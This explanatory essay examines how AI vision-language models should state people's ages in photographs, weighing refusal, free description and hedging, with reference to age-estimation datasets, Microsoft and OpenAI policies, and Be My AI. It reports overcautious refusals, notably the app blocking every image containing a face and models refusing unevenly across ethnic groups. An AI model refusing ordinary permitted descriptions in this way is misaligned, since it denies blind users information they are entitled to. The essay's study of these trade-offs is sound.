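# Apparent age and chronological age when AI models describe people in photographs

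## Looking an age and being an age

Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text and answer in text, can describe a photograph of a stranger in some detail. The description often mentions the stranger's age, and people disagree about what it should say. A photograph shows how old someone looks but not when they were born, and everyday English does not clearly distinguish the two.

A model describing a photograph of a woman at a café table might write "She is 34", "She looks about 34" or "a woman in her thirties".

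"She is 34" is true if she had turned 34, but not yet 35, when the photograph was taken, however old she looks. The present tense is ambiguous, because "is" can refer to the day of the photograph or the day someone reads the description. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32. The model answered 50, close to his age when its training data ended, and still answered 50 when the researchers covered the picture in heavy noise. Their explanation is that the model recognised Smith and recalled his age instead of estimating it from his face. Such an answer can be roughly right for Smith's current age but eighteen years too high for the photograph. The sensible convention for image description is to give the person's age when the picture was taken.

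"She looks about 34" is true if people who see the photograph would, on the whole, put her near 34. Her birth certificate cannot refute it. If she turns out to have been 41, the sentence still stands, provided that observers' guesses do centre on 34. (Whether readers hear it that way, or hear a cautious claim about her real age, is a separate dispute.)

"A woman in her thirties" can refer to either apparent or chronological age. If the woman was 41 when photographed but looks 36, the phrase is true only of her apparent age. A ten-year range is more likely to be correct than an exact age, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity. Captions often use such phrases without a verb like "is" or "looks" to show which age is meant.

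### The two definitions

Chronological age, or "real age", is the time since a person's birth. The research literature also uses the term "biological age", but in two incompatible ways, so it is best avoided here. *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016) uses it for chronological age. *The AgeGuess database, an open online resource on chronological and perceived ages* (Barthold Jones, Nash and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the condition of the heart, the metabolism or the immune system, which can be typical of an older or younger person.

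Apparent age is how old a person looks to observers. Researchers usually measure it by averaging many people's guesses, and the question they ask matters. In *Perceived facial age and biochemical indicators of glycemia*, a medical study, assessors who did not know the participants' ages answered the question "How old is the person in the photo", not how old the person looked, and the researchers took the mean. Apparent age measured this way is the average of many guesses at chronological age from a photograph alone, and it still describes how old the person looks even if every guess is wrong.

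### How apparent age became measurable

Before 2015, computer-vision researchers worked almost entirely with recorded ages. Escalera, Fabian and colleagues (2016), in *ChaLearn Looking at People 2015*, list fifteen earlier face databases, all of which give either a real age or an age group. ChaLearn, which organises machine-learning competitions, wanted a contest on apparent age, so it had to collect the guesses itself. It built a Facebook game in which players uploaded photographs and guessed the ages of the people in other players' pictures. The game produced 1,506 images, and another 3,185 came from AgeGuess, a website that researchers who study ageing had started in 2012. The combined set held 4,691 images and almost 145,000 guesses, with at least ten guessers for each image.

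The two sources rewarded players for different things. The ChaLearn game gave more points the closer a guess came to the *average guess*. AgeGuess, as Barthold Jones and colleagues describe it, gave ten points for the exact *real age*, seven for a guess within two years of it and fewer beyond that, and then showed the player the true answer. Someone who had learned on AgeGuess that flattering light makes a face look younger would have reason to guess higher for such photographs there, but not in the ChaLearn game. Nearly nine in ten of the guesses came from AgeGuess, by the counts in Escalera and colleagues, so the 2015 labels lean towards what practised guessers believed about real age. The difference is probably small for most faces, but neither source measured it.

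For the second contest, the organisers enlarged the set to about 8,000 images and added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to the Facebook players, according to ChaLearn's *2016 Looking at People CVPR Challenge*. Escalera, Torres Torres and colleagues write in *ChaLearn Looking at People and Faces of the World* that the organisers collected so many opinions because judging apparent age is "highly subjective".

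In 2017, *Apparent and real age estimation in still images with deep residual regressors* introduced APPA-REAL, a database with both kinds of age for the same faces. It covers 7,591 images. In *From apparent to real age*, Clapés, Bilici and colleagues (2018) count 260,656 guesses, or about 34 a face. According to ChaLearn's *APPA-REAL DATABASE* page, the files give the number of guesses for each image, their mean, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) and the real age. One face that Clapés and colleagues reproduce, chosen because the gap is large, has a mean guess of 27.69 and a real age of 19.

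With both numbers, we can divide the error in a guess into two parts. Suppose the woman in the café is 31, the mean guess of her age is 34, and one observer guesses 39. That observer is off by eight years. Five of those years are the difference between the observer's guess and the mean guess, which Clapés and colleagues call guess bias. The other three are the difference between the mean guess and her real age, which they call target bias. Averaging over more observers reduces guess bias but not target bias.

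### The ChaLearn score

A contest on apparent age needs a way to mark answers when there is no single correct number. ChaLearn treats the guesses for each image as a bell curve and computes the error as

ε = 1 − exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

where x is the model's answer, μ is the mean guess and σ is the standard deviation of the guesses. An answer equal to the mean guess scores 0, and answers far from it approach 1. A contestant's final score is the average over all images. Real age appears nowhere in the formula.

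Suppose the guesses for a face have a mean of 34 and a spread of 5, and the model estimates 39. The miss is 5 years, which gives 25 when squared, and twice the squared spread is 50. The exponent is therefore −0.5, and the error is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. For the same estimate, the error would be 0.86 with a spread of 2.5 and 0.12 with a spread of 10. As Rothe and colleagues put it, the formula penalises a wrong answer less when the guesses for that face vary a lot.

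The more common measure, mean absolute error, is the average gap in years between estimated and recorded age, regardless of whether the estimate is too high or too low. By this measure, the answer of 39 would be five years off the mean guess in all three cases.

Human guessers do not score zero either. In *Human error level?*, a thread on the contest's forum, Raducu (2015) asked the organisers how well people would do. Another contestant reasoned that a typical person misses by about one standard deviation, which gives 0.39 whatever the spread. The organisers then scored the actual guesses against the mean for each image and got 0.34, but warned that each guess had contributed to the mean it was scored against. The winning system, from Rothe and colleagues at ETH Zurich, scored 0.265, so it came closer to the average guess than an ordinary guesser did. That is a real achievement in predicting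 what people will say about a face, but someone who wanted the real age would still have to deal with the target bias.

Under ChaLearn's *Evaluation metrics*, an image with no prediction receives an error of 1. A model that declines to answer therefore gets the same error as one whose answer is decades off, even when the observers disagreed about how old the person looked.

### Why disagreement belongs to the definition

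A person's birth date determines one correct age, but guesses based on their face vary, and the mean only summarises them. Imagine two women who both have a mean guess of 34. For one, nearly every guess falls between 32 and 36, so "She looks about 34" describes her well. For the other, guesses run from 24 to 44. It would be more accurate to say that people cannot tell her age, because giving only the mean would suggest that they agree. A full statement of apparent age therefore needs the spread as well as the mean.

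Collecting more guesses makes the mean more certain but does not reduce the spread. With 34 guesses and a spread of 5 years, the mean is uncertain by a little under a year (5 divided by the square root of 34). A thousand guesses would reduce that uncertainty to about two months, while the spread would stay near 5 years. Barthold Jones and colleagues report that the uncertainty in guesses arises mainly because the same person guesses differently on different occasions, and much less because people differ from one another. A wide spread is therefore partly a sign that the face gives weak evidence of age.

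Apparent age also depends on who is looking, so "she looks about 34" always means that she looks about 34 to people like those who guessed her age. Of the 4,434 AgeGuess users in Barthold Jones and colleagues' summary, 3,024 identified as white, and the users were not a representative sample of any population. A different group might have produced different mean guesses for some of the same faces.

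### How a model comes to mention age

Users sometimes ask a model to estimate a person's age. *VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.2 Vision, all models from 2024, with an instruction to estimate the age "as a numeric value only". If a model could not estimate the age, it was to return its best guess, with no explanation. The instruction rules out both refusal and qualification, and it does not specify apparent or chronological age. However, one of the two test sets, FG-NET, is scored against real ages, so a model that accurately reported how old each person looked would lose marks when someone looked older or younger than they were.

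More often a user asks only what a picture shows, and the model has to decide whether to mention age and how precise to be. Human annotators faced the same choice for *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), where they recorded each person's "perceived age range" as young, middle, older or unknown. The word "perceived" makes clear that the label describes how old someone looks, whereas "a woman in her thirties" could also refer to her actual age. An annotator who chose "unknown" for age could still describe the same person's gender presentation.

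Age also enters captions when nobody has asked about it. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) compared captions by Dutch, German and English-speaking crowd workers. In all three languages, workers described an older woman in a picture as the grandmother, which combines a judgement about her apparent age with a family tie they had only assumed. Even "woman" implies an adult, and "girl" usually implies a child, though English speakers also use it for young women. If an age inference is any conclusion about a person's age drawn from an image, whether stated as how old the person looks or how old they are, then a description without one has to avoid many ordinary words.

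A writer can claim less than "She is 34" by using a hedge or an age range, which are easy to confuse. A hedge is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, such as "appears to be" or "roughly". An age range, such as "in her thirties", replaces a single number. "She is in her thirties" uses only a range, "She appears to be 34" uses only a hedge, and "She appears to be in her thirties" uses both.

The choice of wording is a matter of policy because some rules class age as a sensitive attribute, a personal trait that calls for special care, as many do with race and religion. Researchers who test models for bias often do the same. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested models for bias on gender, race, age and skin tone by asking them about the personality traits of people in photographs. Every model tested was less likely to attribute most of the negative traits to people aged 20 to 29 than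 to people in general. Judging someone's character from a photograph is an ungrounded inference, a conclusion that the image cannot support. Whether a judgement about age is also ungrounded depends on whether it concerns apparent or chronological age, because a photograph is good evidence of how old someone looks but weaker evidence of when they were born.

Supporters of refusal think a model should never state a person's age, because a picture cannot establish it and a wrong or unwelcome answer can do harm. Supporters of free description would let the model say whatever a sighted person would say about the same picture, including that the woman at the café table is in her thirties. Supporters of hedging want the model to mention age only as an impression, preferably as a range.

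## The case for refusing to state anyone's age

Microsoft removed age estimation from a commercial face-analysis service in 2022, and a year later OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to decline questions about a person's age. Both companies worried mainly about what people might do with the estimates, and neither claimed that age is impossible to estimate from a face.

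### Microsoft's withdrawal of age estimates

Azure Face is Microsoft's online service that returns data about the faces in photographs sent by developers' software. On 21 June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers the features that estimated age, gender and emotional state and those that detected smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft kept the features that detected glasses, head position and image blur.

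For emotion, Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across regions and demographic groups. The problem of definition does not apply to age, because chronological age has an exact definition. For sensitive attributes in general, Microsoft said that access to such predictions could be misused and expose people to "stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services".

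The reasons for dropping age do not include poor accuracy. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure Face* lists improvements to the age estimates in 2018 and again in 2019. Microsoft also retired the facial hair attribute, even though a photograph can show a beard. A supporter of refusal can therefore accept that a photograph is good evidence of a trait and still want the software not to report it.

Microsoft objected to a "general-purpose system". In a companion statement about its internal rules for AI, Microsoft (2022) based the decision on fitness for purpose, meaning that an AI system should be an appropriate solution to the problem it is designed to solve. An age estimator open to any approved developer is not designed to solve a particular problem, so nobody can check whether it is appropriate. The same reasoning explains why Microsoft kept the retired capabilities for "controlled accessibility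 scenarios" and said it would build them into applications such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. In those applications, the company knows what the estimate is for and controls how the app presents it.

### OpenAI's refusals in GPT-4V

In the summer of 2023, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, OpenAI was already concerned about laws that require consent for the use of biometric data and about the chance that the chatbot would make inappropriate remarks about people's faces. OpenAI had also found gender and age bias in CLIP, an earlier model that links images with text.

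The policy appeared in September 2023 in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a safety report on a model that newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people in images, to state their "sensitive traits (e.g. age, race)", or to make ungrounded inferences about them, such as which of two people is more dangerous.

Before release, OpenAI tested how well the model recognised gender, race and age on public face datasets, including FairFace and Labeled Faces in the Wild. For each image, the model chose from five options. OpenAI reports similar accuracy for the three traits and charts the best and worst results for any group. It does not explain whether the correct ages were recorded or judged by annotators.

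OpenAI then argued that even if such a test showed equal accuracy for every group, "differences in downstream impact and harm could still occur" depending on where people used the model. The company gave this as its reason for making the model refuse "most instances" of requests about sensitive traits.

The argument is strong because, unlike most objections to age inference, it doesn't weaken as models improve. Suppose a model estimates age equally well for every group, and a landlord uses it to turn away applicants over 60. All the harm falls on older applicants, including those whose ages the model got right, and a more accurate model would only make the landlord's filter work better. But the argument depends on the landlord using the estimate this way. Telling someone that the woman in a holiday photograph looks about 60 causes no similar harm, and OpenAI itself describes the harm as depending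 on context.

The card gives no separate refusal rate for age. After training, GPT-4V refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal tests, and 50% of those refusals were in the concise style OpenAI wanted. It refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. OpenAI described the model's refusals about people as a whole as "fairly broad but imperfect".

OpenAI presented the policy as provisional. It called refusing ungrounded inferences "a conservative approach" and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. It was already designing an exception for Be My Eyes, an app for blind and low-vision people, whose testers had asked for descriptions of faces. It also left open whether models should be allowed to infer gender, race or emotions.

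### Errors that fall unevenly

If a model never states an age, it cannot overestimate the ages of one group more than another's. Microsoft had reason to take this kind of error seriously. In 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers, and Microsoft concluded that its own pre-release testing had not accounted for the variety of people's speech. An age estimator could have a similar flaw without its developer knowing. (How large the gaps are for age is a question of measurement, which the argument for refusal leaves open.)

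However, refusal rates can also differ between groups. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave six models AI-generated images of people from five ethnic groups and asked neutrally worded questions, collecting 1,000 answers per group from each model. Four of the models almost never refused. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people but 35.4% of those about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The gaps remained with real photographs. The questions were not specifically about age, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, but uneven refusals have persisted. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to alter people's appearance in images and found more refusals when the request involved the word "gay" than "straight", and more for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones.

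A defender of refusal would answer that these models apply the rule badly, and that a model refusing everyone would treat everyone alike. That is right in principle, but in practice a developer still has to check for fairness by comparing refusal rates across groups as carefully as it would have compared errors.

### One model, many millions of answers

A model can misjudge far more people's ages than a stranger could, because it describes so many photographs. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, studied how Facebook automatically writes alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. People were uploading 350 million images to Facebook each day. If every image's description mentioned an age, and one mention in 10,000 hurt somebody, 35,000 people would be hurt each day.

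A single model's mistakes are also likely to be similar. Strangers will guess a range of ages for a woman who looks ten years older than she is, and a few may be right. Services built on the same model will probably all give much the same wrong age. A person describing her photograph can sometimes ask her age or find where she has stated it, but an automatic system working at Facebook's speed cannot.

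Facebook responded with a graded form of refusal. Hanley and colleagues report that its system mentioned a feature only when its confidence was at least about 80%, and that the threshold rose as high as 98% for a few sensitive concepts. The project's leader explained that "no data is better than bad data" in some cases.

Scale alone cannot decide the question, because it multiplies the benefits of descriptions as well as the harms. If the average mention of age does more good than harm, 350 million mentions do a great deal of good. Scale does change how a developer should think about rare harms, because at this volume they will certainly happen to someone. The argument about repeated mistakes is harder to answer, though it is strongest against giving exact ages for adults and very weak against describing a baby as a baby.

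### The model cannot see what the answer is for

A novelist looking for a character, a family dating an old album, and a recruiter who wants nobody over 50 could all ask "How old is this woman?" about the same photograph. A receptionist asked this about a client could ask why the caller wanted to know and judge the reply, but a model has little way of checking what a user tells it. Supporters of refusal conclude that the model should assume the worst case, because a recruiter who plans to discriminate will not say so.

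This argument would be more persuasive if the model were the recruiter's only way of finding out, but a sighted recruiter with one photograph can look at it. The model is most useful to people who cannot see the picture and to those with too many pictures to look at, such as a company sorting 100,000 applicants. The argument is therefore strong against a service like Azure Face, which software can call thousands of times an hour, and weaker against a chatbot that answers one person about one picture. This distinction is imperfect because developers often also sell access to the chatbot's model for use by other software.

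A company could also let its model state ages and prohibit harmful uses of the answers. Defenders of refusal doubt that such prohibitions have much effect. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) surveyed ten leading developers and found that all ten published the uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules. The survey uses 2023 data, so practice may have improved. Even so, a landlord who uses a model on a private computer to filter tenants by age is hard to catch, and a model that never gives an age prevents this use without anyone having to detect it.

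### A rule that is simple to train and audit

Training a model to refuse is simple, as OpenAI's method for ungrounded inferences shows. Testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour supplied the prompts, human reviewers checked them, and OpenAI trained the model to answer each with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Refusals are also easy to mark because a reader can recognise one at a glance. To mark an age estimate, a developer needs the person's birth date or many people's guesses, and must decide how large an error to accept and how much hedging to require.

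The rule is much less simple when nobody has asked about age, because many everyday words for people imply one. Facebook faced this problem even with a list of only 200 common concepts. It removed 103, including "young", which it considered "fuzzy and context-dependent", but according to Hanley and colleagues it kept "baby" and "child". That is a sensible compromise, because people agree much more about who is a baby than about who is young. But a rule with these exceptions no longer forbids inferring age, and someone has to decide word by word what to allow.

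Auditors can easily count refusals to a fixed list of questions, but it is harder for them to find out what the refusals conceal. Liao and colleagues point out that a biased description leaves text for an auditor to read, while a selective refusal "produces silence". *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with strong safeguards refuse so many questions in existing bias tests that the tests cannot reliably measure their bias. To avoid this problem, its method gives the model a photograph as information about the user and then asks for something unrelated to the person, such as a story or the explanation of a term. None of the models refused, and the jobs and fields of study in GPT-4o's stories were still skewed by gender. A model can evidently respond to a trait in a photograph without naming it. If the same is true of age, refusing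 to state a person's age does not stop a model from treating people differently because of it.

### Does refusing to mention a trait imply that it is shameful?

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, raised this objection in 2025, when the company relaxed its rules for editing images in ChatGPT. She wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the model used to refuse requests such as making a person in a picture look heavier or making their eyes look more Asian, and that these refusals were "unintentionally implying these attributes were inherently offensive".

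Jang's objection easily extends to age, though Jang was not writing about it. Suppose a model describes an old man's coat, walking stick and the dog beside him, but declines to mention his age. People usually avoid mentioning a trait when they think it is embarrassing, so a reader could take the omission as a judgement on being old.

Defenders of refusal have a good reply, at least for direct questions. In Jang's examples, the user names the trait and the model only has to draw it, so a refusal is almost certainly about the trait. When a user asks how old a stranger is, the model has a different reason to refuse, because it would have to assert something it does not know. A doctor's receptionist who will not give out a patient's age does not suggest that the age is shameful. Defenders can add that a consistent rule covers people of 25 and 75 alike, and so singles out neither.

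This reply works only if users can tell why the model refused. "A photograph can't show when someone was born" gives a reason unrelated to shame, while the short apology that OpenAI preferred for ungrounded inferences gives no reason. Consistency matters too. The uneven refusals in *Physiognomy Revisited* are what Jang's objection would lead us to worry about, because a model that refuses more often over "gay" than over "straight" does single out one group. The reply is weakest for open descriptions like that of the old man, where the user hasn't asked for a birth date and the model would only be reporting what anyone can see.

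Jang objected more generally to broad restrictions. She said they "always feel safest (and easiest!)", but that they make people justify small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. She made an exception for people under 18, for whom OpenAI chose stricter protections.

### What current terms require

Few current rules are as strict as those Microsoft and OpenAI once had. Most restrict what customers may do with a model, but not what answers the model may give.

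Meta's licences for its Llama models come closest to a general prohibition. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to infer demographic information about individuals "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has a similar clause, which exempts anyone who has obtained the right under applicable law. Neither clause mentions age, but age is demographic information in the ordinary sense. Under both policies, whether a company may caption a photograph "a woman in her thirties" therefore depends on the law where it operates.

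Meta did not carry the clause over to Muse Glimmer, its newer open model, which also accepts images. It released the model in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, calling the new terms "markedly different from Llama". Meta's rules for developers who build apps for its AI glasses (Meta, 2026) restrict the use of faces to identify people, except for approved uses such as accessibility, but include no rule about estimating people's age.

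OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid classifying individuals by their personal traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes". The policies do not define that phrase or list age as an example. The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of biometric categorisation outright. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists race, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation among the traits covered, but not age. A landlord who sorted tenants by apparent age would probably break OpenAI's rule, but it is much less clear that someone who asked ChatGPT to describe a holiday photograph would.

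The Azure Face documentation, last updated in March 2026, still lists age among the retired attributes. Microsoft's code of conduct for customers of its AI services is less strict. Since 2025 it has prohibited them from inferring a person's "specific age" but not an age range.

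## The case for describing people as a sighted onlooker would

Anyone who can see a family photograph can tell roughly how old each person in it looks without asking, and nobody thinks it wrong of them to notice. A blind person depends on a description, and if it leaves out age, they may be the only one in the room who doesn't know whether the picture shows a toddler or a pensioner. Supporters of free description consider this unfair and think a model should tell a blind user what a sighted onlooker would see.

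Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, has guidelines for the people who describe its collection. The guidelines, quoted by Hanley and colleagues, state that if a describer can see something, "it should be shared with those who cannot see it". Under such a rule, describers have to justify leaving out a visible fact.

The equal-access argument covers only apparent age, because that is what an onlooker can see. By this argument, a blind user is entitled to know that the woman at the café table looks to be in her thirties, but not to know her birth date, which the people at the next table don't know either. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised Cooper Hewitt, makes a similar distinction about race. Bahram says describers mention skin colour because they can see it, but not ethnicity, because they would have to infer it.

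The argument also applies only to people who cannot see the picture, so it does not justify a landlord's use of software to sort tenants by age. A company could allow descriptions of age only in apps for blind people. That would be a reasonable compromise, but blind people use ordinary chatbots too, and it would be odd for a chatbot to require proof of blindness before telling them that a photograph shows a child.

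### Be My AI in 2023

Be My Eyes began as an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. In March 2023 it started work with OpenAI on Be My AI, a feature that sends a user's photograph to GPT-4V and returns a written description. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people had tested it by early August, according to OpenAI, and by September 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

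The early testers received descriptions of faces. One of them was Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who runs an employment agency and lives in Wellington, New Zealand. That summer, Deccan Herald reported, the app stopped describing people's faces to Mosen and displayed a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Mosen thought he should have the same information as a sighted person. The newspaper's examples of remarks about faces that worried OpenAI concern gender and emotional state, not age.

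In September, Be My AI's behaviour changed several times in two weeks. On 8 September, users of AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, reported that the app was describing faces again. Within days it had stopped. David Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, says that the app went from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained one, so users also lost descriptions of clothes, settings and activities. One AppleVis user, who had been exchanging selfies with a partner who is also blind, wrote that it felt as if someone had pulled out their eyes. Another had just got married and could not get descriptions of the wedding photographs.

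In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023), Be My Eyes said that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them because of "legitimate privacy considerations", and that it shared its users' frustration. It distinguished identifying a person, which raises difficult legal questions, from describing one. Its testers wanted basic descriptions to check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs. The company warned that it might not be able to fully restore such descriptions in the short term.

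The app was describing faces again the next day. Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened, who said only that the feature was working and referred back to the earlier statement.

A week later, on 25 September, OpenAI said it was designing ways for the app to describe faces and people without naming them. In the same document, which also set out GPT-4V's refusals, OpenAI accepted the equal-access argument for blind users, acknowledging that testers were asking for what a sighted person learns "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror".

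The dispute was about faces in general, and age was never the main issue, but descriptions of people usually included age words. One of the first descriptions a user posted to AppleVis after face descriptions returned was of five people outside a restaurant at night, "two adults and three children". An earlier one was of "a young boy, possibly in a school photo", and Redmond's example begins with "a young man" beside a lake. None of the three objected to the age words, and the newly married user gave the app "bonus points for calling me young".

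### What the app does about age now

According to Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI*, still online in August 2026, the app can describe pictures containing faces but cannot identify the people or give "detailed information" about them. The page does not mention age, so it is unclear whether "in her thirties" would count as detailed information.

In practice, the app has mentioned age. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI and collected 50 of its descriptions from participants and social media. The age descriptions they report include "old" and "late twenties or early thirties". The social media examples date from September 2023 to March 2024, and Be My Eyes moved to a newer OpenAI model in May 2024, so the app's wording may have changed since. Still, the help page has no rule against mentioning age.

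The exception is Illinois, where the app does not describe faces at all. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of biometric data such as face scans, and companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars in cases brought under it. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions are legal there but says it is being cautious. A court decision supports its position. According to *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against Meta under the Illinois law because nobody could use the face scan in question to identify the person. Be My Eyes probably wrote its explanation before that ruling, since it calls the 2008 law 15 years old.

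### How professional describers treat age

Audio describers, who tell blind audiences what is happening on a screen or stage, routinely mention age. Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* tells them to describe the most significant visible traits of the main characters, and its list includes "late thirties, fifties, teenage" alongside hair texture, build and height. The guide evidently treats age as something a viewer can see, whereas it tells describers not to guess a character's race, ethnicity or gender identity if they cannot confirm it and the plot has not established it.

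Museums do much the same with broader categories. Cooper Hewitt and the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago both give their describers a list of age words, from "baby" and "toddler" through "teen" and "adult" to "older person". Hanley and colleagues found no obvious restrictions on using these words, although both museums restrict words for gender and race.

The most detailed evidence comes from the theatre. *Describing Diversity* (Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock, 2020) reports on a project by Royal Holloway, University of London, and VocalEyes, a British audio description charity. The project included a review of 26 Audio Introductions, 10- to 15-minute recordings that describe the set and characters before a play begins. Most gave characters' ages by decade, such as "in their 70s" or "mid-40s". Some instead used euphemisms or gendered phrases, such as "mature" and "elderly spinsters".

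Hutchinson and colleagues also criticised descriptions that implied a judgement, such as one of a character who is "also in her early 40s but dresses much more colourfully". The word "but" implies that women in their early forties dress drably. They did not conclude that describers should stop mentioning age. Their questionnaire for actors asks for the character's approximate age, with "early 20s" as an example, and they give their own ages when introducing themselves to readers.

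In *Erasure or over-exposure?* (2023), the audio describer Louise Fryer discusses the same 26 introductions. Fryer lists age among the "socially sensitive markers" that describers rely on to tell characters apart, along with race, body shape, gender and disability, but reports no separate finding about age. Fryer mainly argues that the audience's right to access can conflict with the dignity of the people described. Describers who dwell on a difference expose the person to stigma, but leaving it out erases it for blind listeners.

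If a describer mentions age only when someone looks old, listeners will learn that everyone else is youngish and that being old is an exception worth mentioning. Netflix's remedy is to describe the same kinds of trait for all the main characters. For a model, that would mean saying "a man in his twenties" as readily as "a woman in her seventies".

### What blind people say they want

Researchers have studied blind people's wishes about age less than the strength of feeling in 2023 might suggest. In 2020 Abigale Stangl and colleagues studied what blind people want from image descriptions. Hanley and colleagues report that participants wanted detailed information about people, and that their wishes varied between settings such as news, dating sites and social media. On social media, they wanted to know people's gender, race and physical appearance. Xie and colleagues add that a follow-up study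 found preferences also depended on what the user was trying to do.

In 2021 Cynthia Bennett and colleagues interviewed screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender about descriptions of race, gender and disability. Hanley and colleagues report that these users thought concrete visual details were generally more appropriate than identity categories, but accepted the categories when they were central to a picture's meaning.

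Neither summary mentions age. People who want to know about physical appearance presumably also want to know how old someone looks, though the interviews by Bennett and colleagues suggest that some would rather hear that a woman has grey hair than that she is "older".

The interviews by Xie and colleagues are more direct. Two of the 14 participants complained about age. One said that the app had overestimated her daughter's age by a year, which is a very small error by human standards. The other objected that it had called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". These complaints were about accuracy and wording, and neither amounts to a request that the app refuse to describe age. With only 14 participants, the study cannot show how common either view is.

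Michele McDonnall's *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About “Sighted” Assistance* reports on a larger survey, in which 75 of the 76 people who gave an opinion of Be My AI in 2023 had something positive to say. One used it for people-watching. Another had never cared about the photographs that friends and family sent, but now collected the descriptions as "the equivalent of my photo album". The survey's published results do not cover age.

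### Why a ban on age inference collides with ordinary words

A model that could make no age inferences would have to describe the picture of two adults and three children outside a restaurant as one of "five people". The listener could not tell that this was probably a family outing, because five colleagues at the end of a shift would get the same description.

The difficulty is that many nouns for people indicate age, not only "woman" and "grandmother". "Boy" means a male child, "teenager" means someone aged 13 to 19, and "elderly man" includes an age group. Even "nurse" and "police officer" imply that the person is an adult.

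Gender is easier to leave out than age. Hanley and colleagues note that in 2020 Google changed its image-labelling service to return labels such as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". A describer who avoids gender can still write "child", "teenager" or "adult". But a ban on age inference also rules out "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which are most of the ordinary words for gender, and leaves the describer with "person" or stilted phrases like "a male person".

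Calling someone a "person" can also hide what a picture is about. Somebody photographs a baby's first steps, or a woman at her ninetieth birthday party, because of the person's age. "A person walks towards another person" accurately describes the first photograph, but it would be useless to a grandparent who wanted to know what their daughter had sent.

A supporter of refusal could reply that the rule was only ever meant to cover numbers and decades, not ordinary nouns. That rule would be workable, much like Facebook's compromise over "young" and "baby", but it is hard to justify on the grounds that age is sensitive and precise claims about it are worse than vague ones. "Teenager" covers seven years and "toddler" about two, while "in her thirties" covers ten, so the rule would allow the narrower claims and forbid the broader one. The better defence is that people can recognise a toddler more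 reliably than they can tell 39 from 41. This is a good reason to treat the words differently, but it depends on accuracy, so it would also let a model give adults' ages if it became accurate enough.

### Grey hair, wrinkles and height

A describer can avoid judging a person's age by describing the visible evidence and letting the listener draw the conclusion. "A woman with grey hair" is true whatever her age and, unlike "an old woman", doesn't put her in a category. Fryer cites the psychologist Lerita Coleman, who observed that calling someone "a redhead", instead of saying that they have red hair, makes them seem fundamentally different from other people. "An old woman" may have a similar effect.

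A describer who says a woman has "grey hair" to avoid calling her old will know that most listeners will infer that she is old anyway. Suppose she is 38 and went grey early. A sighted viewer probably won't be misled, because they can also see her skin, her posture and perhaps the small child on her lap, but a blind listener who hears only about her hair probably will be. The describer, who can see all the evidence, has left the listener to guess her age from one piece of it.

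The describer could add more details, such as her unlined face and the young child with her. With enough details, the listener can work out roughly how old she looks, so the description supports the same inference about age in more words. With too few, the listener loses information. The method also fails for an old man who is bald or dyes his hair, unless the describer mentions his wrinkles, and many people would probably rather be described as "in his seventies" than as "a man with deep wrinkles".

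Height is the natural substitute for age when describing children, and it works even less well. A photograph shows height only by comparison with something else. "A short person" could be an adult. "A person who comes up to the other's waist" will make most listeners think of a child, which is right for most pictures but wrong for some adults with dwarfism. Sighted people usually tell these adults from children at a glance, by the face and body proportions.

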